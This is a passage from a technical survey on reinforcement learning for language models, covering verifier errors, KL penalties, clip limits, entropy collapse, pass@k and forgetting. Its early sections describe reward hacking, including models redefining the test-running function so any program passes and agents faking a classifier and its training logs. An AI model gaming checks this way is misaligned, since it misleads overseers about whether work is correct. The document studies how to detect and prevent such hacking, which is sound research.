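With a verifier, the equivalent of a reward model's error is a wrong answer that passes the check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate the share of responses that pass, $p$, from the share of passing responses that are wrong, $q$. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, true accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during training while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The reward has gone up by a third, but accuracy has fallen from 54 to 48 percent. In general, accuracy falls whenever

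$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The training log alone cannot prove that reward hacking is happening. Two tasks can have the same prompts and verifier even though the verifier accepts only correct answers in one and some wrong answers in the other. The rewards are identical, so the gradients, KL and sampled text are too, and no monitor that relies only on them can distinguish the tasks. A KL penalty, or any other restraint computed only from the policy and the verifier, also has the same effect on both tasks, so it cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers.

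This is a worst-case result. A penalty can still help when the starting model has good habits, because staying near that model then uses outside information about what is correct. The same is true of gradient regularization, but when Moya and colleagues tried it on a small simulated problem, the probability of accepted errors still rose.

Their language-model experiment is an extreme case. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to rewrite a string of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two. The prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, and supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to sometimes copy it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

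Auditing randomly chosen accepted responses fixed the reward hacking. The trainer looked up whether each audited answer was correct and adjusted the update to make the wrong ones less probable. It first removed the component of this adjustment parallel to the reward gradient, so that to a first approximation the pass rate kept rising as fast as before. Accuracy reached 97.2 percent when the trainer audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when it audited a quarter of them.

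### When staying close preserves the hacks

A KL penalty also preserves whatever hacks the starting model has. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The model learned single-digit multiplication from a verifier that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each of 64 problems. At the start, 12.8 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

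The result depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to 2.5 percent. All 64 problems use the same weights, so the 63 problems that reject a given answer push its probability down everywhere, including on the one problem that accepts it. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, no problem pushed its probability down, and the share averaged 16 percent.

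Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 to the case with separate wrong answers returned the share of hacks to the starting model's level, and accuracy dropped from 0.978 to 0.821. With that share of hacks and no other errors, accuracy would have been about 0.87. So roughly two thirds of the loss came from the return of the hacks. The rest came from answers that the verifier rejected, because the penalty also kept the policy from learning the task fully. The coefficient is far above those used with real verifiers, and the model is tiny, but the experiment shows that a KL penalty can increase hacking by pulling the policy toward a model that hacks more.

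### Coding tasks with exploitable tests

Coding tasks are a more realistic test because a model can sometimes pass them by tampering with the checks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding runs in which a model could define its own version of the function that runs the tests, so that any program passed. Without regularization, 49.8 percent of responses used this exploit and had an incorrect solution when the evaluation used the same kind of instructions as training. The paper introduces a regularizer that suppressed the exploit and kept the gain in accuracy.

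Ordinary KL penalties compare the policy and the reference model on response tokens. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* instead applies the penalty to the two models' predictions on prompt tokens and leaves the response unpenalized. Across three tasks, this kept the hacking rate under 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under standard training, and true accuracy was equal or better. Copying internal activations for the prompt from one model to another could also transfer or reduce the hacking, which suggests that part of what the model learns is a different interpretation of the task. If this holds up in larger runs, the choice of which tokens to penalize will matter more than the strength of the penalty.

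*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also constrains the direction in which the model moves instead of the distance. It builds on Cai and colleagues' finding that a few directions in weight space account for most of the useful change, and projects each gradient onto a path of trusted updates.

The results of all such tests depend heavily on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After supervised fine-tuning on hacks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new problems much more readily than the Qwen models did. A run without reward hacking on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will be safe on another.

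### Learning rate and clip range as causes or brakes

Few experiments both vary the learning rate and measure hacking, and the best one is the toy multiplication study. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, a rate of $10^{-3}$ left the average share of hacks slightly above its starting level, with wide variation between runs. At $3\times10^{-3}$ the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs. The verifier's reward was nearly the same at both rates. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the three lowest rates suppressed hacking and the two highest increased it. The learning rate can therefore affect which of several equally rewarded policies training reaches, and a developer who chooses a rate by reward alone could pick the one that leads to more hacking. The rates in this study are about a thousand times too high for a real language model.

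There is less evidence about learning rate for full-size models. Ackermann and colleagues tried rates of $1\times10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ on AlpacaFarm, but only with the KL penalty or gradient regularization. They chose $3\times10^{-6}$ for runs with a penalty, with resets and with neither. Gradient regularization worked best at the highest rate, so smaller steps don't explain why it outperformed the other methods. Other studies keep the rate fixed. For example, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses $7\times10^{-5}$ in every condition when it compares interventions in a hackable environment. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether that rate encouraged the hacking.

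There is even less evidence on clipping, because none of these experiments varies the clip range while measuring true reward. Limiting drift per update, as PPO does, seemed to help in the OpenAI runs. But the TMax agents faked a classifier and its training logs despite a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a strict limit on each update.

A lower learning rate or a tighter limit on each update is best treated as a way to delay reward hacking. If hacking takes 400 steps to spread instead of 100, checking at the same interval of steps gives four times as many checkpoints from before it has spread.

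### Signals to watch

The most useful signal is a score that is not used in training, measured on held-out prompts. For code, the score can come from tests that the model cannot read or edit. For a learned reward or a judge, it can come from a stronger judge in a different model family, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

The gap between proxy and true reward gives earlier warning than the true score alone, because the two scores usually diverge before the true score starts to fall. To measure the gap, the scores must be on a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton shifted each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, then adjusted the proxies so that their predicted preferences matched the gold model's confidence. Another useful check for a learned reward model is to label a few hundred pairs of recent responses and count how often the model picks the better one.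 Further training on the reward model is pointless if its accuracy is approaching 50 percent.

Logging the gradient norm adds no overhead. In the runs with a weak judge, the norm rose as hacking began, so a sustained rise is a good reason to inspect samples at once. It also jumps after every reference reset, when nothing is wrong. A low norm late in training does not by itself rule out hacking, because once a hack has taken over, every response in most groups can pass, and those groups contribute no gradient. At a pass rate of 99.4 percent, this would be true of about 95 percent of groups of eight responses.

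Someone also has to read the high-reward responses. If 100 randomly chosen accepted responses contain no hacks, the true rate is probably below 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300 responses with no hacks. Comparing the responses with the starting model's responses to the same prompts makes it easier to notice new behaviors, such as stray tags, empty reasoning or code that touches the test files.

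Verifier errors that recur across many prompts deserve attention first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their verifier that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed the single wrong answer that was accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers scattered across problems. At the higher learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher with the first repair, although the verifier's reward stayed above 0.97 in both cases.

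After the reward is repaired, resuming from a checkpoint that predates the hack is safer than resuming from the latest weights. According to the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the reward gradient favors hacks more strongly when they make up a larger share of accepted responses, other things being equal. If training resumed from the latest weights, any exploit that the repair missed would therefore be favored more strongly from the start.

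## Checking for lost diversity

A policy can stop making mistakes and still become narrower, giving the same correct answer in the same way every time. Extra attempts then stop helping on hard problems, and training finds fewer new solutions to reward. An accuracy test that scores one response per prompt can't detect this loss of diversity.

### Token entropy, distinct solutions and pass@k

The cheapest measure of diversity is token entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token:

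$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy at each position is a sum over the vocabulary. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent, and 0.056 nats when one has 99 percent and another has 1 percent. Training logs usually show the average over all positions in the sampled responses. Entropy collapse means that this average has fallen to near zero.

A model's responses can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and scored the diversity of its responses in several ways. After GRPO, a diversity measure based on short word sequences had risen from 0.41 to 0.50, while one based on meaning had fallen from 0.22 to 0.19. If a task has several right answers, a more direct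 check is to sample many responses to each prompt and count the distinct correct ones.

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, so researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy, which some papers estimate from 32 samples and call mean@32. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a problem are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

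$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a starting model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 61 percent. The trained model does much better on average with a single attempt but has nearly lost the ability to solve the second problem.

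Entropy and pass@k both depend on the sampling temperature, so comparisons between checkpoints need the same settings throughout.

### Why equally good answers don't stay equally likely

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) warned in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone inevitably collapses a language model's distribution. When one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives only that response. Collapse is harder to explain when several responses tie for the highest reward, because any mixture of them earns the same reward.

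Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the narrowing by how often each answer gets reinforced. They consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, each set by its own logit. Under plain gradient ascent, the logit of outcome $i$ grows at the rate $p_ia_i$, where $a_i$ is its reward minus the average reward. Therefore

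$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_ia_i-p_ja_j$$

If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one grows faster, which makes it more common still.

Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 6 percent of the time, correct answer B 4 percent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The odds of A over B start at 1.5 to 1. Solving the equations shows that the odds reach 4.4 to 1 when the policy is right 90 percent of the time, and 12 to 1 when it is right 99 percent of the time. The shift then slows because, with few wrong answers left, the advantages of A and B approach zero.

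Sinha and colleagues prove this collapse only for plain gradient ascent, although they call it independent of the optimization algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for its effect on the probabilities, the log odds change at the rate $a_i-a_j$, which is zero for equal rewards. Adam follows neither rule exactly. Sampling noise can also upset a balance, because an answer that happens to appear more often in a batch is reinforced more.

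Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If six of eight responses give answer A, two give answer B, and both answers are correct, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each A response and 4 for each B response. In a grid game with several equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the scaled version found them all. If an outcome means a final answer, the method can't help on problems with a single right answer, because every correct response has its reward multiplied by the same number, which GRPO's standardization cancels.

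### Preserved odds and magnified gaps

A KL penalty gives the policy a reason to keep more than one good answer. Under the reward-tilted solution, the odds between two responses are

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y_1)}{\pi_\star(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay the same as under the reference model for any $\beta$. A small $\beta$ greatly magnifies any difference in reward. With $\beta=0.01$, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 between responses that were equally likely under the reference model.

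Correct answers can receive different rewards when the reward combines correctness with small bonuses for length or format, or when it comes from a learned reward model, which rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. A pure 0/1 verifier gives all correct answers the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings, even perfect optimization of the objective produces a narrow policy. A small KL coefficient concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest reward, and among answers with equal rewards, the policy keeps any imbalance in the reference model. As with the rare exploit in the earlier example, a rare answer can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher. If the reference model makes one answer 20 times as likely as another, but the rarer answer's reward is 0.1 higher, the two become equally likely at $\beta=0.1/\ln 20$,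 or about 0.033. Below that value, the rarer answer becomes the more likely one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as a guarantee against collapse, because the best policy gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce. This is true but offers little protection in practice, since a nonzero probability can be as small as one in 22,000. However, preserving an existing imbalance isn't a loss of diversity, and with a 0/1 reward the penalized optimum is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference model. The claim that the objective is designed to collapse is therefore strongest when rewards differ slightly.

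Real runs can lose more diversity than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The optimum would have kept the starting model's odds of producing each number. Any run that settled on 2 went against the starting model's preference, which suggests that the feedback and sampling noise described above contributed to the collapse.

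### Replacing reverse KL with forward KL

Since forward KL grows without limit when a policy abandons something the reference model does, it might seem a better guard against collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward KL penalty is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference odds. Unequal rewards are a different matter. The table assumes that the reference model gives each of two answers half of the time, and that one earns 0.1 more than the other.

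| Coefficient | Odds under reverse KL | Odds under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | About $10^{43}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

Forward KL magnifies small gaps far less than reverse KL does. On fresh data, GRPO's usual KL estimator, k3, has the same gradient as forward KL. The last column therefore describes GRPO's choice of a single token better than the exponential formula does.

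Even so, ordinary training lost diversity with both forward and reverse KL in the test with 1 and 2. GX-Chen and colleagues compared only these two penalties, so their experiments don't show whether another divergence would do better.

Their own remedy, MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), changes the reward instead. In each batch, it considers the responses whose reward is above a threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, $z$. It then gives every response $y$ above the threshold the reward

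$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In the reverse-KL solution, the bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses become equally likely. In many MARA runs, the model learned to output 1 and 2 almost equally often. On chat prompts, the average number of functionally different responses was 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and reverse KL, and 4.62 with MARA and forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured by meaning did not improve over GRPO. The bonus also grows as a response becomes less probable under the reference model, which gives extra reward to long or strange responses that pass the threshold.

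### Rare tokens and the upper clip limit

Clipping affects diversity differently, by limiting how quickly a rare token can become common. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 percent gets no further upward gradient once it reaches 1.2 percent, while a token at 80 percent can rise to 96 percent. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change called Clip-Higher.

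The extra room is small. A token at 1 percent can now reach 1.28 percent per batch, so it needs at least 19 batches to reach 95 percent instead of 25. A token at 80 percent no longer has an effective upper limit.

Li and colleagues also compared the two settings in their BandPO paper. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, entropy collapsed early under the ordinary clip but remained stable with the higher limit. Raising the limit also increased average accuracy on three competition benchmarks from 17.6 to 20.5 percent, and pass@32 from 32.6 to 40.6 percent. It improved neither score on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

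A higher limit can also allow too much entropy. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen3-8B-Base for 300 steps with no KL penalty. Entropy fell to near zero with GRPO's ordinary clip but grew out of control with DAPO's limits. Both this study and the BandPO experiments used several updates per batch. With only one update per batch, the clip limits would not matter.

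### Opposite effects of the two limits

The lower limit also affects entropy, but in the opposite direction from the upper limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two effects by training models on random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Entropy also fell when the loss included a KL penalty.

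Park and colleagues' explanation depends on how unevenly language models spread probability over tokens. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token at least 70 percent of the probability at 88 percent of positions. Since the upper clipping limit has no effect on tokens above 83 percent, it mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more likely, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops rare tokens from becoming even less likely, which raises entropy. When they trained a randomly initialized model, which spreads probability almost evenly, entropy stayed roughly constant.

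To test this under ordinary training conditions, researchers copied a model and its AdamW optimizer state after one update, then ran the second update with different clip settings. The upper limit lowered entropy 2.3 to 2.9 times as much as the lower limit raised it, so a symmetric clip lowers entropy overall.

They also removed each limit in turn while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with genuine rewards. The scores below are percentages, averaged over four benchmarks and three runs.

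| Clip limits | mean@32 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 38.0 | 53.5 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 | 50.2 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 | 58.5 |

Removing the upper limit improved pass@32 by 5 points with almost no change in average accuracy. Entropy still fell during training because learning from genuine rewards also suppresses wrong responses. Without the upper limit, results on one benchmark, MATH500, varied widely between runs, so removing it completely may be risky.

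In a grid of 15 settings on a smaller model, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy. If entropy is falling too fast, a developer can raise the upper clipping limit or tighten the lower one. Logging the share of tokens that hit each limit makes it easier to choose which one to change.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Entropy also falls without any clipping when training reinforces tokens that are already likely. For one small step of the natural policy gradient, Park and colleagues' analysis gives a change in entropy of

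$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,\,A)$$

at each position, apart from a factor for how often the position occurs. The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Reinforcing an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one usually raises entropy.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that act on the tokens contributing most to this covariance. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Clip-Cov randomly selects a few of these tokens and removes their gradients, regardless of their probability ratios. KL-Cov keeps the gradients of the tokens it selects but applies a KL penalty that can limit their updates.

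The reason for managing entropy comes from a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $R$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy. If entropy starts at 1 nat, the first half of its fall brings 62 percent of the available gain. On this view, a run that uses up its entropy early has little left to gain. The formula describes a pattern in the runs, however, and doesn't prove that lowering entropy causes the improvement.

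Clip-Cov had mixed results in later comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10.2 to 17.1 percent. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it scored below GRPO on four of six benchmarks. These scores are average accuracies, so they don't measure how many different solutions the method preserved.

### Clip limits that depend on a token's probability

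Several 2026 methods give rare tokens more room and common tokens less. RIPO (Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization), from Cai and colleagues, keeps the ratio within

$$|\rho-1|\le\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the token's probability under the sampling policy. With $\delta=0.02$, a token can rise from 1 to 2.4 percent, or from 80 to about 93 percent, before it loses its gradient. The default in the experiments was 0.05, though, which is looser than an ordinary clip of 0.2 at every probability. The gains at that setting therefore can't come from tighter limits on common tokens.

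The experiments also measured pass@k on AIME 2025, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base. All values are in percent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 20.4 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| DAPO | 20.6 | 33.4 | 37.4 | 40.0 |
| RIPO | 30.4 | 43.2 | 50.8 | 60.0 |

DAPO had far higher entropy than GRPO but solved four fewer problems in 128 attempts, on a benchmark of only 30 problems. Entropy from random or incoherent choices doesn't help a model find solutions, so high entropy can be as misleading as low entropy. On HMMT 2025, another competition, DAPO again scored slightly lower than GRPO (26.7 against 30.0 percent), while RIPO scored 45.3 percent.

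Li and colleagues give the best evidence that which tokens are clipped matters more than how many. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as the ordinary rule. Under the ordinary rule, tokens with a probability below 20 percent that hit the upper limit made up about a fifth of all clipped tokens, and as much as 60 percent in the first 50 steps. BandPO reduced that share to almost zero, and its final entropy was 0.2, compared with 0.02 under the ordinary rule. Its pass@32 was 42.0 percent, only slightly above Clip-Higher's 40.6 percent.

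Loosening BandPO's limits on common tokens to match Clip-Higher's lowered average accuracy on all four models tested. Cai and colleagues saw a more severe failure when they gave RIPO a much larger budget for increases in token probability than for decreases. Entropy exploded, reward dropped suddenly, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 43.8 percent to below 30. Raising the upper limit therefore works only within a range, even when the limit depends on the token's probability.

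Chen and colleagues vary the limits over time. Their most successful schedule for Qwen2.5-Math-7B first gives the probabilities of rare tokens extra room to rise, gradually removes that room by the middle of training, and then gives them extra room to fall. This schedule reached 33.1 percent accuracy on AIME 2024, against 24.4 for GRPO and 30.5 for Clip-Higher, which uses a fixed higher limit. On Qwen2.5-7B the gap was smaller, with 17.0 percent for their method, 15.9 for GRPO and 16.5 for Clip-Higher. Midway through training, their schedules had about the same pass@1 as the other methods but better pass@32, as one would expect if the early phase preserves alternatives.

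### Learning rate and training length

A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ does not prevent entropy collapse. GRPO's entropy fell to near zero at that rate in both the RIPO and BandPO experiments. Neither study varied the rate, so they can't show whether a lower one would preserve more diversity at the same accuracy.

The equations for equally good answers suggest that a lower learning rate might only delay the loss of diversity. In that example, the odds of 12 to 1 depend only on the starting probabilities and on reaching 99 percent success. A lower rate makes the policy take longer to reach that level but doesn't change the odds there. In real training, smaller steps should reduce the random part of the drift, so a lower rate could still help somewhat. A fair test would compare pass@k between runs with different rates at the same pass@1.

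Entropy doesn't fall evenly over a run, and some of the early fall is useful. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with Clip-Higher and no KL penalty. Accuracy rose quickly at first while entropy dropped, and then both leveled off. Most of the early drop in entropy came from incorrect responses, and the tokens whose entropy fell fastest were unrelated to mathematics. Responses with garbled text, mixed languages or missing final answers became rarer.

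On the plateau, more than 99 percent of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. Most of the learning happened in the few uncertain tokens where the reasoning could go in different directions. An early fall in entropy is therefore no reason to stop a run if pass@k is still rising. A further fall during the plateau is more worrying, because the model has already stopped producing the obvious junk.

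### The pass@k dispute

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds to what a model can solve or only makes it find existing solutions more often. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both sides. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with few attempts, but that their base models overtook them with many attempts (large $k$). The ProRL team replied that such studies had stopped training too early and reported that much longer training led to solutions in regions the base model had not explored.

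Lucky guesses can also raise large-$k$ results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing produces the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. A base model that overtakes the trained model at that point may have guessed some of its answers. Checking the reasoning in the successful responses, or using problems whose answers are hard to guess, removes most of the advantage from guessing.

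A base model's score can also understate its ability. In the RIPO experiments, the 8-billion-parameter starting model scored only 3.8 percent on AIME 2024, while the 4-billion-parameter one scored 10.0 percent. The larger model may have failed partly because it formatted answers incorrectly or didn't finish them, and training can fix those problems without teaching it new mathematics. This may help explain why GRPO's pass@128 was more than three times the starting model's, a result that seems to contradict Yue and colleagues.

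Yao and colleagues argue that both sides may be right about different stages of training. At first, the policy mostly samples familiar approaches and reinforces the successful ones, while the probability of a rare but better approach hardly changes. Once the familiar approaches dominate, they earn about the average reward, so their advantage approaches zero. If the policy then samples the better approach, that approach has a positive advantage and can become more likely.

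For example, suppose the familiar approach succeeds 60 percent of the time and the rare one 95 percent. When the policy uses the familiar approach almost exclusively, the rare one has an average advantage of about 0.35. Training can reinforce the rare approach only when it is sampled, so if its probability has fallen to one in a million, longer training may never recover it. If both approaches always succeed, the rare one has no advantage and the second stage can't restore it.

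The theory leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, but it suggests training only on responses with negative advantages, which avoids directly reinforcing the dominant approach. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, this gave competitive accuracy and largely preserved the base model's diversity.

With a 0/1 reward, the reward-tilted policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective succeeds at least as often as the reference model on every problem. Any loss at large $k$ must therefore come from how training approaches that optimum, with limited samples and weights that all problems share. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2 percent of groups of eight responses contain no success and provide no reward signal. Updates on easier problems change the same weights and can erase the rare solution.

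A KL penalty in the loss can protect that solution, unless the trainer drops groups whose advantages are all zero, as Ai2's does. Clipping can't help because such groups have no gradient to clip. Keeping these groups just for the penalty, or sampling more responses to hard prompts, might help the model keep more of its original solutions.

ProRL combined a small KL penalty with reference resets, a higher upper clip limit, varied tasks and thousands of steps, so its results don't show which control matters most. For a new run, the most informative check is to compare the starting model's pass@k curve with those of several checkpoints on each problem. The average can stay level while the model starts solving some problems and stops solving others, so only a list of the problems it no longer solves shows whether the policy has narrowed.

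## Checking for lost capabilities

Training a model on one kind of task can damage its other skills. A model trained only on mathematics may get worse at following instructions, writing code or refusing dangerous requests, and neither its reward nor its pass@k on mathematics would show the loss. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

### InstructGPT's falling test scores

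*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model of human preferences. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But during reinforcement learning, scores fell on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing plausible continuations) and a test of French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax".

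The scores fell even though the reward already included a per-token KL penalty toward the supervised fine-tuned model. OpenAI's remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the updates. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the parts of the combined objective, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

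where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model, $z$ is a pretraining document and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. This greatly reduced the losses, and people liked the model's answers as much as before.

The KL penalty compares the models only on responses to the training prompts, so damage on text unlike those prompts may not affect the penalty. The added term instead rewards the policy for still predicting the kind of text it originally learned from.

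### RL's Razor

Later experiments found much less forgetting, even with no penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in simulation. For each task they compared reinforcement learning, using a reward of 0 or 1, with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example answers for fine-tuning on mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote the ones for chemistry.

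"RL's Razor" measured forgetting in language models with six benchmarks unrelated to the new task: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), IFEval (following explicit instructions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HumanEval (programming). For the robot, the test was opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the old tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost old skills, most sharply after training on mathematics.

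None of the three controls explains the good retention. Neither the language-model runs nor the robot runs used a KL penalty. The runs made only one or two passes over each batch, so clipping had little effect. The learning rates ranged from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, at least ten times the common $10^{-6}$, and overlapped with the rates for supervised fine-tuning.

Those rates are not a recommendation, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and drew their curves through the ones with the best trade-offs between new and old skills. A single untuned run could do much worse, as Gan and colleagues' web agent did at $1\times10^{-5}$.

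### Forward KL as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Language models would have required too many long runs, so they built a toy version. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on only the digits. The new task was to tell even digits from odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They measured forgetting on the clothing task.

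For each candidate, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

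The 0.96 figure comes from this toy network. Forward KL gave 0.71 on the language models, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to noise in measuring KL and accuracy. Reverse KL did almost as well as forward KL in the toy task, so the reverse KL already in a training log may be a usable warning sign.

The digit task also shows how two policies with perfect accuracy can differ in KL. Suppose the starting network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18 percent, with 10 percent left over for odd labels. A policy that drops the odd labels and keeps the even ones in equal proportions has a reverse KL of 0.11 nats. One that always answers "0" is equally accurate but has a reverse KL of 1.71 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct label distribution closest to the starting network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The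 fine-tuned network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so in this task the learned distribution mattered more than the training method.

### Why a model's own samples lead to nearby solutions

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the gap: it trains on the model's own responses, and it makes wrong ones less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chemistry model with four methods and found that the gap came from training on the model's own responses. GRPO has both features. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct responses preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from other models' right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

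The reason is easiest to see if the model samples many responses and keeps only the correct ones. Let $p$ be the starting policy, $S$ the set of correct responses and $q$ any policy that always succeeds. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ is the starting policy restricted to its correct responses. Filtering a model's own samples for correctness therefore gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL. Answers from another model can be arbitrarily far from the starting policy.

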